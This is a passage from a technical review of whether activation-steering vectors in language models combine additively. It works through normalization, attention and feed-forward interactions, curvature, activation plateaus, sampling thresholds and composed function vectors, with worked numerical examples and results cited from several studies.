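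They first checked whether an activation vector's length holds any information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity, since normalization would discard it. For the sentiment of movie-review sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe was right 92.5% of the time on raw activations, 92.4% on activations scaled to length 1, and 53.4% on the length alone. Results were similar for the other models and datasets, so normalization loses almost no information about these concepts.

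Aparin and Gaintseva define a concept score as the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector. If the steering vector is perpendicular to h, this score equals the share r/√(1 + r²) from above. They rotated activations to a chosen score without changing their length, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 multiplied the average perplexity by 1.7, 8 and 152.

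They steered with one vector at a time, but the dilution formula gives the strength needed for two perpendicular vectors. For both to have a score of c, each must be c/√(1 − 2c²) times as long as h.

| Score wanted for each vector | Length needed, one vector | Length needed, each of two | Share of h left, one vector | Share of h left, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
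| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 4.95 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Two perpendicular vectors cannot both score above 0.71, however strong they are. Increasing their strength can therefore make up for dilution when steering is mild, but it soon does a lot of damage. Two vectors with scores of 0.5 leave as much of the original activation as one vector with a score of 0.7. If the damage depended only on how much of the original activation remains, adding the second vector would raise perplexity from 8 times its normal level to 152 times. This is a prediction from the geometry, and an experiment with pairs of vectors could test it.

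The length of the steered activation also affected perplexity, but it had little effect on steering toward the concept. At a score of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut the rise in perplexity from 152-fold to 84-fold, and making it 10% shorter increased the rise to 263-fold. Performance on the steering tasks varied by only 2.5 percentage points over the same range.

Stretching an activation enlarges all its parts equally, and the next attention layer receives the same normalized copy either way. This counts against Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer activation has more room for other information. The effect of length has to come from the skip connection, which carries the activation forward without normalizing it. Later updates change the direction of a longer activation less, which may protect it from the poor updates that a strongly steered activation causes.

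Activations also differ in length, so a fixed strength doesn't give every token the same score. Among generated tokens, length typically varied by 11% to 21% of the average in six of the models and by 90% in the base Llama-3.1-8B. The same two vectors can therefore dilute each other more at one token than at another.

Sometimes the normalization at a single layer is the obstacle. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The unsteered model scored 14%. Vectors at layers 22 and 25 raised this to 36% and 38%, but those at layers 23 and 24 raised it to only 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalization at the input of layer 25. The gap was smaller when the model always picked its most likely token, with 31% and 33% for layers 23 and 24 and 37% and 41% for layers 22 and 25.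 The problem persisted even though training could give each vector any direction and length. A pair of vectors that works poorly at one layer may therefore work better a layer or two away.

### Products in attention

An attention head multiplies each token's normalized activation by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that total 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

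Suppose u and v change the query q by q_u and q_v, and the key k of one earlier token by k_u and k_v. Leaving dilution aside, the new score is

(q + q_u + q_v)·(k + k_u + k_v)

Multiplying this out gives two terms, q_u·k_v and q_v·k_u, that do not appear when the researcher adds u or v alone. Together they make up the interaction term for the score.

Suppose the head divides its attention between two earlier tokens, and the query and both keys are single numbers equal to 1. The French vector raises the query to 2, and the brevity vector raises the first token's key to 2.

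| Vectors added | Score of first token | Score of second token | Weight on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| French | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Brevity | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 88% |

The French vector alone has no effect on the weights, but it amplifies the effect of the brevity vector.

This happens only because the brevity vector changed just one of the keys. If it had raised both keys to 2, the scores would have stayed equal and the weights at 50%. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas adding a vector to the queries shifts attention toward the tokens whose keys match it. Because the weights total 1, adding the same vector to every value adds that vector to the head's output, so the effects of two such changes add without interacting.

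Steering every token equally should cancel many of the cross terms in attention. The cancellation is imperfect because normalization divides each token's activation by a different length. It also fails if a researcher steers only the reply, because the prompt's keys then stay unchanged.

How much this matters depends on whether a steering vector works mainly through the attention weights or through the values, and the evidence differs between behaviors. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering draws attention away from tokens that matter for other tasks, and that this effect grows with steering strength. Keeping attention nearly constant protected performance on those tasks but prevented much of the intended gain in truthfulness.

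*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that when a model was steered on refusal, freezing the attention weights as they were without steering made little difference. Removing the steering vector's effect on the attention value vectors, or its direct effect on the feed-forward layers, changed the average success rate of harmful requests by at least 45%.

The vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved more like the refusal vector. More than half of its benefit remained when they added it after the final layer's attention instead of before. Adding it only to the values of one head recovered the rest, while adding it to the queries or keys of any single head did little. Two vectors of this kind should combine well in attention, but the feed-forward layer can still make them interact.

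### Products in feed-forward layers

In Llama and similar models, the feed-forward part is gated. Each of its neurons computes two different weighted sums of the normalized activation, a and b, and outputs

SiLU(a) × b, where SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a))

SiLU(a) is close to zero when a is very negative and close to a when a is large. Suppose a and b both start at 1, the French vector raises a to 2, and the brevity vector raises b to 2. The neuron's output, SiLU(a) × b, is 0.73 with neither vector, 1.76 with French, 1.46 with brevity, and 3.52 with both. Adding the two separate increases to 0.73 gives only 2.49, so the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the separate ones. The neuron may push the final logits in either direction, so the interaction can help or hurt the intended behavior.

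Cross terms also arise between changes made in different layers. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, give a minimal example. A network copies its input x along two paths and multiplies the copies, so it computes x². One intervention adds δ₁ before the paths split, and the other adds δ₂ to one copy afterwards. The output becomes

(x + δ₁ + δ₂)(x + δ₁)

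Alone, the first intervention changes the output by 2xδ₁ + δ₁², and the second changes it by xδ₂. Together they change it by the sum of these effects plus δ₁δ₂. With x = 3, δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, the output rises from 9 to 16 with the first intervention, to 15 with the second, and to 24 with both. The separate effects of 7 and 6 add up to 13, but the combined effect is 15, so the interaction is 2.

The example also shows why linear estimates go wrong. At x = 3, the slope of the output with respect to δ₁ is 6, but the second intervention raises it to 8. A linear estimate made before adding anything uses the slope of 6, so it misses this change.

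Ernst and colleagues then looked for such effects in Llama 3.2 3B as it translated English words into French. They changed some of the 16 attention-head neurons that a linear estimate ranked as most helpful, both singly and in pairs from different layers. Some of these neurons lowered the logit of the correct word instead of raising it. The paired neurons interacted, and giving the two neurons different strengths produced the best result.

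One method repeatedly re-estimates which neurons to change and by how much, given the changes already made. With 64 neurons, it reached an average accuracy of 89% in Llama 3.2 3B and 87% in Qwen 3 8B on six tasks such as translation and naming capitals. Picking the neurons by separate linear estimates and scaling them all together reached 66% and 53%. Interactions explain only part of this gap, because the better method also sets a separate strength for each neuron. The interventions are also much sparser than a steering vector, which usually changes every entry of the activation.

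### The interaction term as curvature

A single formula covers normalization, attention and feed-forward layers together. Let f be the measured output as a function of the activation at the steered layer, and let

g(s, t) = f(h + s·u + t·v)

where s and t run from 0 to 1. The points h + s·u + t·v fill a parallelogram with corners h, h+u, h+v and h+u+v. At a fixed t, the effect of adding u is the total of the slopes along the way:

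g(1, t) − g(0, t) = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂s) ds

The interaction term is this effect at t = 1 minus the same effect at t = 0. That difference is in turn the total change in the slope as t goes from 0 to 1, so

I(u,v) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²g/∂s∂t) ds dt

By the chain rule, the second derivative inside the integral equals uᵀHv. H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, also called the Hessian, and it describes how the slope in each direction changes as the activation moves. Since u and v are constant, only H needs averaging:

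I(u,v) = uᵀH̄v

where H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram. This is why effects add at any angle when f is affine, since H is then zero everywhere.

If the curvature stays about the same, halving both vectors, u and v, divides the interaction by four but only halves the separate effects. This is why the effects of weak vectors tend to add better than those of strong ones. The interaction can't exceed the length of u times the length of v times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram they span.

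The average has to cover the whole parallelogram, because the curvature at h alone can miss the interaction. In the dilution example, where h, u and v are all perpendicular, uᵀHv is exactly zero at h, which would predict no interaction. But when u and v are as long as h, the interaction is −0.13.

Testing each vector separately can also miss an interaction between them. For the earlier readout that multiplies an activation's two entries, a second-difference test, which compares adding and subtracting one vector, would find no curvature for u = (1, 0) or v = (0, 1). It measures uᵀHu and vᵀHv, which are both zero. The interaction comes from uᵀHv, which only an experiment that adds both vectors can detect.

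### Measured interactions between parts of a model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the curvature formula for activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies the output of one part, such as an attention head, from one run into the other. In the proof, u is the difference between the two prompts in that part's output, and v is the difference in everything that reaches later layers without passing through that part. The four corners of the parallelogram correspond to adding neither difference, only u, only v, or both.

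They studied patching, but the same algebra covers steering vectors because the proof doesn't depend on where u and v come from. The proof requires a smooth f, and they show that softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm are all smooth. The interactions they measured may differ in size for steering vectors, since activation differences between two natural prompts may be shorter and point in directions more typical of the model's activations.

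The interaction is often close to zero in transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers produced by a compiler called Tracr, and in 99 of them every interaction was below 10⁻⁵. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interactions can therefore arise only where one operation uses two changed variables, such as when it compares two counts.

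Trained language models behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by their effect on a task, once with the rest of the model running on the original prompt and once with it running on an altered prompt. Without interactions between a head and the rest of the model, the two rankings would have a correlation of 1.

| Task and model | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
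|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | Two names trade places | 0.92 |
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | All names are new | 0.51 |
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 medium | All names are new | 0.15 |
| Finishing a later year, GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows use the same model and task, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.51 comes from the choice of prompts. This fits the formula, since prompts that differ more make u and v longer. The very low figures may overstate the problem, because most heads hardly affect these tasks and a tiny interaction can change how the heads rank.

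The name task gives an example of an interaction inside a model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name to the output. Restoring the most important of these heads in a run on the altered prompt raised the score by 2.58, but removing it from a run on the original prompt lowered the score by only 0.29. The interaction of −2.28 accounts for the difference.

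Other heads act as backups. Removing one of these lowered the score by 0.05 on its own, but by 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues had removed the three main name-copying heads. Another head in the backup group went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads showed almost no such change, so redundancy doesn't explain every interaction.

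Feed-forward layers can also compensate for each other. On the task of completing a later year, removing the second feed-forward layer lowered GPT-2 small's score by 0.37, and removing the third lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the 0.89 sum of the separate drops. If steering vectors disturb parts that normally compensate for each other, adding the vectors could have a larger effect than testing each one alone would suggest.

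### How much of the curvature comes from normalization?

Normalization is probably not the most important nonlinearity, although it is the easiest to calculate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small to work without layer normalization, then comparing the real effects of replacing an activation with estimates based on the slope of the output. The estimates were about as inaccurate as before, but they should have improved if normalization were the main source of curvature. The attention and feed-forward layers therefore seem to cause much of the error on their own, at least in this small model. However, fine-tuning could have made those layers more nonlinear to compensate for the lost normalization.

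Steering closer to the output avoids more of these nonlinear parts. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the softmax remain, so two vectors added there should have nearly additive effects on the logits if they are short compared with the activation. But the intervention is also weaker. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for the last layer reached 29% accuracy, while most of those for earlier layers reached 35% to 40%. Much of the last-layer vector's effect was to make the model begin its reply with "To". Appending that word to each prompt gave about three-quarters of the same improvement.

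## How strong can a push be before its effects stop adding?

A Taylor expansion shows why weak vectors add better than strong ones. If f is a smooth measure of the output and s is the strength of both vectors, u and v, then

f(h + su) = f(h) + s(∇f·u) + ½s²(uᵀHu) + …

where ∇f lists the slopes of f at h, and H is the Hessian from the curvature formula. The slopes cancel in the interaction term, which leaves

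I(su, sv) = s²(uᵀHv) + …

The interaction therefore shrinks with the square of s. Suppose that at full strength each vector raises a logit by 1 and the interaction is 0.4:

| Strength of both vectors | Each separate effect | Interaction | Interaction as a share of the summed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 5% |

Small changes to the input of any smooth function have effects that approximately add, so finding that very weak vectors add reveals little about a particular model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the linear representation hypothesis in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They note that much of the evidence for it shows only local linearity, which they attribute to all continuous functions. The function must also have a slope at the point in question. For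 example, |x| is continuous, but at x = 0 pushes of 0.1 and −0.1 each raise it by 0.1, while both together leave it at 0. Using smaller pushes doesn't reduce the error relative to their size.

The practical question is whether effects still add at strengths that visibly change the model's behavior.

### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues answer part of this question with a simplified model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. The model has no attention, feed-forward layers or normalization. It stores a vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The analysis assumes that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

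Adding a difference-of-means vector then changes the logit of each token z by M(z) per unit of strength. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the target concept, minus the average after contexts without it. At strength α, the probability of z is proportional to p(z) × e^(αM(z)), where p(z) is its original probability.

Although every logit changes in a straight line, most probabilities rise and then fall. A token gains probability only while its rate is above the average rate, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering favors tokens with high rates, which raises this average until it overtakes all but the highest. Suppose the target concept is joy and there are three tokens, with rates of 2, 1 and 0:

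| Strength | "joyful" (rate 2) | "happy" (rate 1) | "the" (rate 0) | "joyful" or "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of 2.25 and then declines in favor of "joyful". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those of tokens in it. There may therefore be a useful range of strengths in which unrelated words are becoming less likely but several relevant words are still probable.

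The last column follows an S-shaped curve, which the theorem describes with the tanh function, a rescaled version of the logistic curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. The strength axis may also need stretching, because log-odds can rise unevenly with strength. In the table, the log-odds of a joy word rise by 1.16, 1.34 and 1.57 over the first three units of strength, because the faster-rising "joyful" makes up a growing share of the joy words' probability. A concept that contains neither the highest-rate nor the lowest-rate tokens loses all its probability at large strengths, positive or negative.

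If vectors u and v change a logit at rates M_u and M_v, adding both at strengths α and β changes that logit by αM_u + βM_v. In this model, the effects on logits therefore add at any strength, and they interact only through the softmax.

### Damage from weak vectors

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, as the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. For small strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that steering raises it by

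½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of M(z) over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the damage, while the effect on the logits only doubles, so weak steering gets its effect cheaply.

The same calculation for a sum of two vectors gives

½V_u α² + ½V_v β² + C αβ

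where C is the average covariance of their rates. All three terms shrink with the square of strength, so making both vectors weaker doesn't make the damage additive. The Taylor argument fails here because cross-entropy has no slope at zero. If the two vectors raise the same tokens by the same amounts, using both does four times as much damage as using one. If their rates are uncorrelated, it does twice as much.

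### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions by steering eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. Of the tokens that were most likely at very high strength, the probability of most rose and fell as strength increased, while that of a few kept rising. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at large strengths.

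They sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept appeared in each reply. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but an appendix describes the prediction as only "more often true than false". It failed more often in early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt removed much of the early rise. With the usual prompt, the judge accepted any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score doesn't mean the reply was usable.

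### When steering drowns out the prompt

At very large strengths, a real transformer's output depends only on the direction of the steering vector. Each layer normalizes its input, so its update stays bounded however long α × v becomes. Eventually α × v outweighs the original activation and all the updates put together. The final normalization removes its length, and the logits approach

W × Norm(v)

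where W is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. Since the prompt no longer matters, further steering can't make the predictions much worse, which explains why cross-entropy levels off.

For two vectors at the same large strength, the limit is W × Norm(u + v). If they are perpendicular and equally long, RMSNorm makes this

0.71 × (L_u + L_v)

where L_u and L_v are the logits that each vector would produce alone in the limit. Addition predicts L_u + L_v − L_h, where L_h is the logits without steering. The prediction is wrong about the size of the effects, and it still depends on the prompt when the real output doesn't. Words that suit both vectors may do well, but they won't answer the user's question. Doubling both strengths now changes nothing, while increasing the strength of u alone eventually erases the effect of v.

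### Measured responses to strength

Between the two extremes, researchers have to measure the response. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. At seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matched a behavior. They fitted a straight line to the average differences and called its slope "steerability", a measure that Braun later adopted, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai.

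Fitting a line doesn't test whether the response is linear, and Tan and colleagues chose logit differences partly because they expected them to be more linear than probabilities. But the overall pattern of slopes hardly changed when they used other ranges of strengths, which is some evidence against strong curvature. Results also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. For several behaviors, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

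*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that a slope over this range does not separate a vector's maximum effect from the strength needed to produce it. Suppose two vectors both raise a logit difference by 2 per unit of strength up to a strength of 1.5, but one vector's effect levels off at 3 and the other's at 20. Raising the strength to 3 would then increase only the second vector's effect.

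Probabilities stop changing linearly at lower steering strengths than logits do. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte et al., 2024) found that the probability of a concept appearing in the output followed a tanh curve. It also found that cross-entropy rose with the square of the strength, which the later theory supports only near zero strength.

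The clearest evidence for a wide linear regime comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of earlier questions in the prompt with answers that fit the persona. Their model of the log-odds of an answer that fits is

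log-odds = a × m + b + g × N^(1−c)

with four constants, a, b, c and g, fitted for each persona. At strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

The formula adds the effects of steering and examples, with no interaction between them. Suppose b = −4, g = 1 and c = 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. Without steering, the persona's answer reaches 50% probability after 16 examples. With a vector that adds 2 to the log-odds, it does so after 4. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the number of examples needed in real data, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual numbers.

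In this case, behavior changes visibly while the effects still add in log-odds. The linear regime ran from steering strengths of −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two. Bigelow and colleagues chose ranges in which the response kept moving in one direction, and reported that beyond them the effect was no longer proportional to steering strength. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Most importantly for sums, Bigelow and colleagues combined one vector with examples, not with a second vector, and two vectors that each have a linear response alone can still interact.

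### Plateaus

Other experiments found almost no response to small pushes and a sudden response to larger ones. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activation early in GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, the angle produced by adding a perpendicular vector 0.84 times as long as the activation. Activations made from random numbers did not show this initial flat response.

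In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost evenly, as it did in untrained models. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. They found similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

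A plateau doesn't contradict the Taylor argument, because a smooth function can be almost flat in one place and steep in another. Suppose a late part of the model responds to an early activation x with

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

and x starts at 0. The table gives the changes in f when two vectors each push x by the same amount:

| Push from each vector | One vector | Addition predicts | Both vectors |
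|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.00 |

The effects add well only when they are too small to notice. At a strength of 0.3, neither vector does much alone, but together they cross the edge of the plateau. At 0.6, either vector is enough, so the second adds little. A log-odds scale would straighten this curve, but it wouldn't explain the plateaus in real models, because Janiak and colleagues found similar jumps in logit differences and in the last layer's activations, before any softmax over the vocabulary.

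In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward layers. Holding the outputs of these layers constant removed the plateaus, while holding attention outputs constant changed little. The feed-forward layers were much more sensitive to their input at the edge of a plateau than in the middle. A version of the model without layer normalization had almost identical plateaus.

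They also found that plateaus get flatter and edges sharper as more layers separate the push from the measurement. This may help explain why Bigelow and colleagues measured straight-line responses instead of plateaus. Steering researchers usually try many layers and pick one that responds well, often near the middle. The plateau experiments mostly pushed activations in the first few layers, often in directions not chosen for their effect on behavior.

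### Two concepts at the edge of a plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far two vectors together must push an activation to leave its plateau. They used six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and 318 nearly perpendicular pairs of difference-of-means vectors, for concepts such as gender, wealth and natural or programming languages. If x and y are the pushes along the two vectors, each divided by the push needed to leave the plateau with that vector alone, the edge lay close to the curve

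xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept vectors and about 2 for random directions. Results for concept vectors were similar in the other five models.

An even mixture needs 50% of each vector's own threshold if p = 1, 71% if p = 2, and 74% if p = 2.3. Even a perfectly linear model need not give p = 1, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the distance that a late activation moved. Perpendicular movements combine by Pythagoras, which gives p = 2. With p = 2.3, the push required is only about 5% larger than with p = 2.

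They interpret the result as error correction, in which the model responds to individual features and suppresses mixtures that might be noise, but acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a more general robustness. Under either explanation, a mixture that leaves the plateau can still produce both intended effects. In one example, adding vectors for poverty and femininity to Gemma-2-9B produced a story about a homeless woman.

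A steered activation may not have a plateau around it. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found none of the plateaus that surround real ones. If steered activations also lack plateaus, a second vector could have a larger effect after the first than it would have alone.

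### Building vectors from a first-order approximation

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the Taylor expansion to construct steering vectors. They first fine-tune a separate adapter, a small set of weight changes, for each behavior. They then multiply adapter k by a strength s_k and add all the adapters to the model's weights. The activation at a given layer becomes

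h′(s) = h + s₁ × ∂h′/∂s₁ + s₂ × ∂h′/∂s₂ + … + remainder

Each derivative measures how the activation starts to change as one adapter is turned up from zero. Averaging the derivative over many prompts gives the steering vector for that behavior, so combining behaviors means adding their vectors.

Approximating the effect of a push by adding vectors introduces two errors. The first is the remainder that the linear approximation leaves out. It is at most half the squared length of s, the vector of strengths, times the sum of each activation entry's greatest curvature with respect to those strengths. Halving all the strengths therefore cuts this bound to a quarter or less. The second error comes from using one average vector for all prompts. Its mean squared size is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between input activations and Q is an upper bound on how fast the derivatives change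 between inputs. Both bounds apply to activations, so they don't guarantee that a behavior appears in the text.

To reduce these errors, Kunda and colleagues also train a correction for each combination of behaviors, multiplied by the product of their strengths. With two behaviors, the method can add a third vector for the pair, which supplies an interaction missing from the plain sum. Training pushes the model toward a target in which each adapter's changes to the log-probabilities are added together. A second stage then scales the corrections to limit curvature.

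They trained adapters for heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language, then tested every combination. A behavior's score is the share of replies that show it, pooled over the cases where it was requested alone, in a pair or with both others. The table gives the average over the three behaviors, with the corrections included in every column but the first:

| Model | Difference of means, one layer | First-order vectors, one layer | First-order vectors, all layers | Adapters themselves, all layers |
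|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.5% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.2% | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Judging roughly from the last two columns, the approximation loses 11 points on Qwen, 44 on Mistral and 34 on Gemma. The corrections mattered mainly on Qwen, where first-order vectors without them scored 55.4% at one layer. They added less than 2 points on Mistral and Gemma. The scores pool single and combined requests, so they don't measure how often all the requested behaviors appeared in the same reply. On Gemma, at most 0.5% of replies to requests for analogies contained them under first-order steering, so the three behaviors almost never appeared together.

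### How sampling creates thresholds

Kunda and colleagues generated every reply by always picking the most likely token, which can turn a steady change in logits into an abrupt change in the reply. Suppose the logit for starting a reply in French is 6 below the logit for starting in English, and each of two vectors raises the French logit by 4. With either vector alone, the French logit is still 2 below and the reply is in English. With both, it is 2 above and the reply is in French. Neither vector appears to do anything alone, although their effects on the logit add exactly. Averaging over prompts smooths out this jump, because different prompts switch at different strengths.

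Random sampling can also hide a change. If steering raises that gap from −10 to −6 logits, the probability that a reply starts in French rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and a researcher who reads 100 replies will probably see none in French. Raising the gap by another 8 logits brings the probability to 88%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that concepts that seemed unaffected by steering in Park and colleagues' experiments may have changed in probability but remained too rare to appear in samples.

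Reply length affects the apparent threshold. If a judge passes any reply containing a joy-related word, and each of 100 tokens independently has a 0.1% chance of being one, about 10% of replies pass. At 1% per token, 63% pass, and at 10% nearly all do. Real tokens aren't independent, since each one becomes part of the context for the next. One French word makes another more likely, so a small change in the first few tokens can determine the language of the whole reply.

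A researcher can separate these effects from interactions inside the model by comparing logits on fixed text, where no sampled token changes what follows. The researcher can then repeat the comparison with both vectors at half strength. If the vectors are weak enough for the Taylor approximation to hold, the interaction should fall to about a quarter of its original size.

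## Can task vectors be added to make compound tasks?

A function vector makes a model perform a task on its input, such as naming a country's capital, while a cheerfulness vector changes how the model writes. Tasks are a harder test of addition than styles because one step of a compound task often has to use the result of another.

### How to extract a function vector

Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a language model will probably answer "light". The prompt never names the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for the attention heads that carry this information to the last token. Their procedure for GPT-J has four steps:

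1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it again on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show what the task is.
3. During these runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over 18 tasks, and keep the 10 heads out of 448 with the largest rise.

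The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task. They added the vector to the last token's activation at layer 9 of 28, in prompts with a question but no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 6% to 58%. In Llama 2 70B, where they used 100 heads, it rose from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only questions that the models answer correctly after ten examples.

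Also in 2023, Hendel and colleagues introduced a simpler alternative called a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the whole activation of the last token, which is the final arrow in the prompt above. The researcher injects it at the same position in a new prompt that has no examples. A task vector therefore contains everything the model holds at that position, while a function vector contains only the output of the selected heads. When Todd and colleagues averaged whole activations over many prompts and added the average to GPT-J's activations, accuracy on the six tasks reached only 10%.

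A function vector works differently from the offset between two word embeddings. No single offset can turn every word into its opposite, but the function vector for opposites makes GPT-J give the opposite for about half of the words. Another function vector makes it give the next item in a sequence, including Monday after Sunday and January after December. Function vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers, where a vector that contained the answer should still work, so they seem to trigger processing in the layers that follow. The result of adding two of them therefore depends on how those layers respond to the sum.

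### Building a task from three others

Todd and colleagues tested addition on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". The First-Copy task is to repeat the first item (Italy), First-Capital is to name its capital (Rome), and Last-Copy is to repeat the last item (France). They combined the function vectors for these three tasks to get one for naming the capital of the last country (Paris):

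Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This is the word-analogy parallelogram with tasks in place of words. It would be exact if each function vector were the sum of a part for the position, a part for the operation and a part s that all the vectors share:

(s + last + copy) + (s + first + capital) − (s + first + copy) = s + last + capital

Function vectors contain s because they are averages, not differences, and the formula keeps it exactly once.

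The next table compares three ways of getting GPT-J to perform eight such tasks on the last word of a list. The extracted vector comes from examples of the compound task itself, and the composed vector from the formula.

| Task on the last word | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Capitalize | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
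| Capitalize first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

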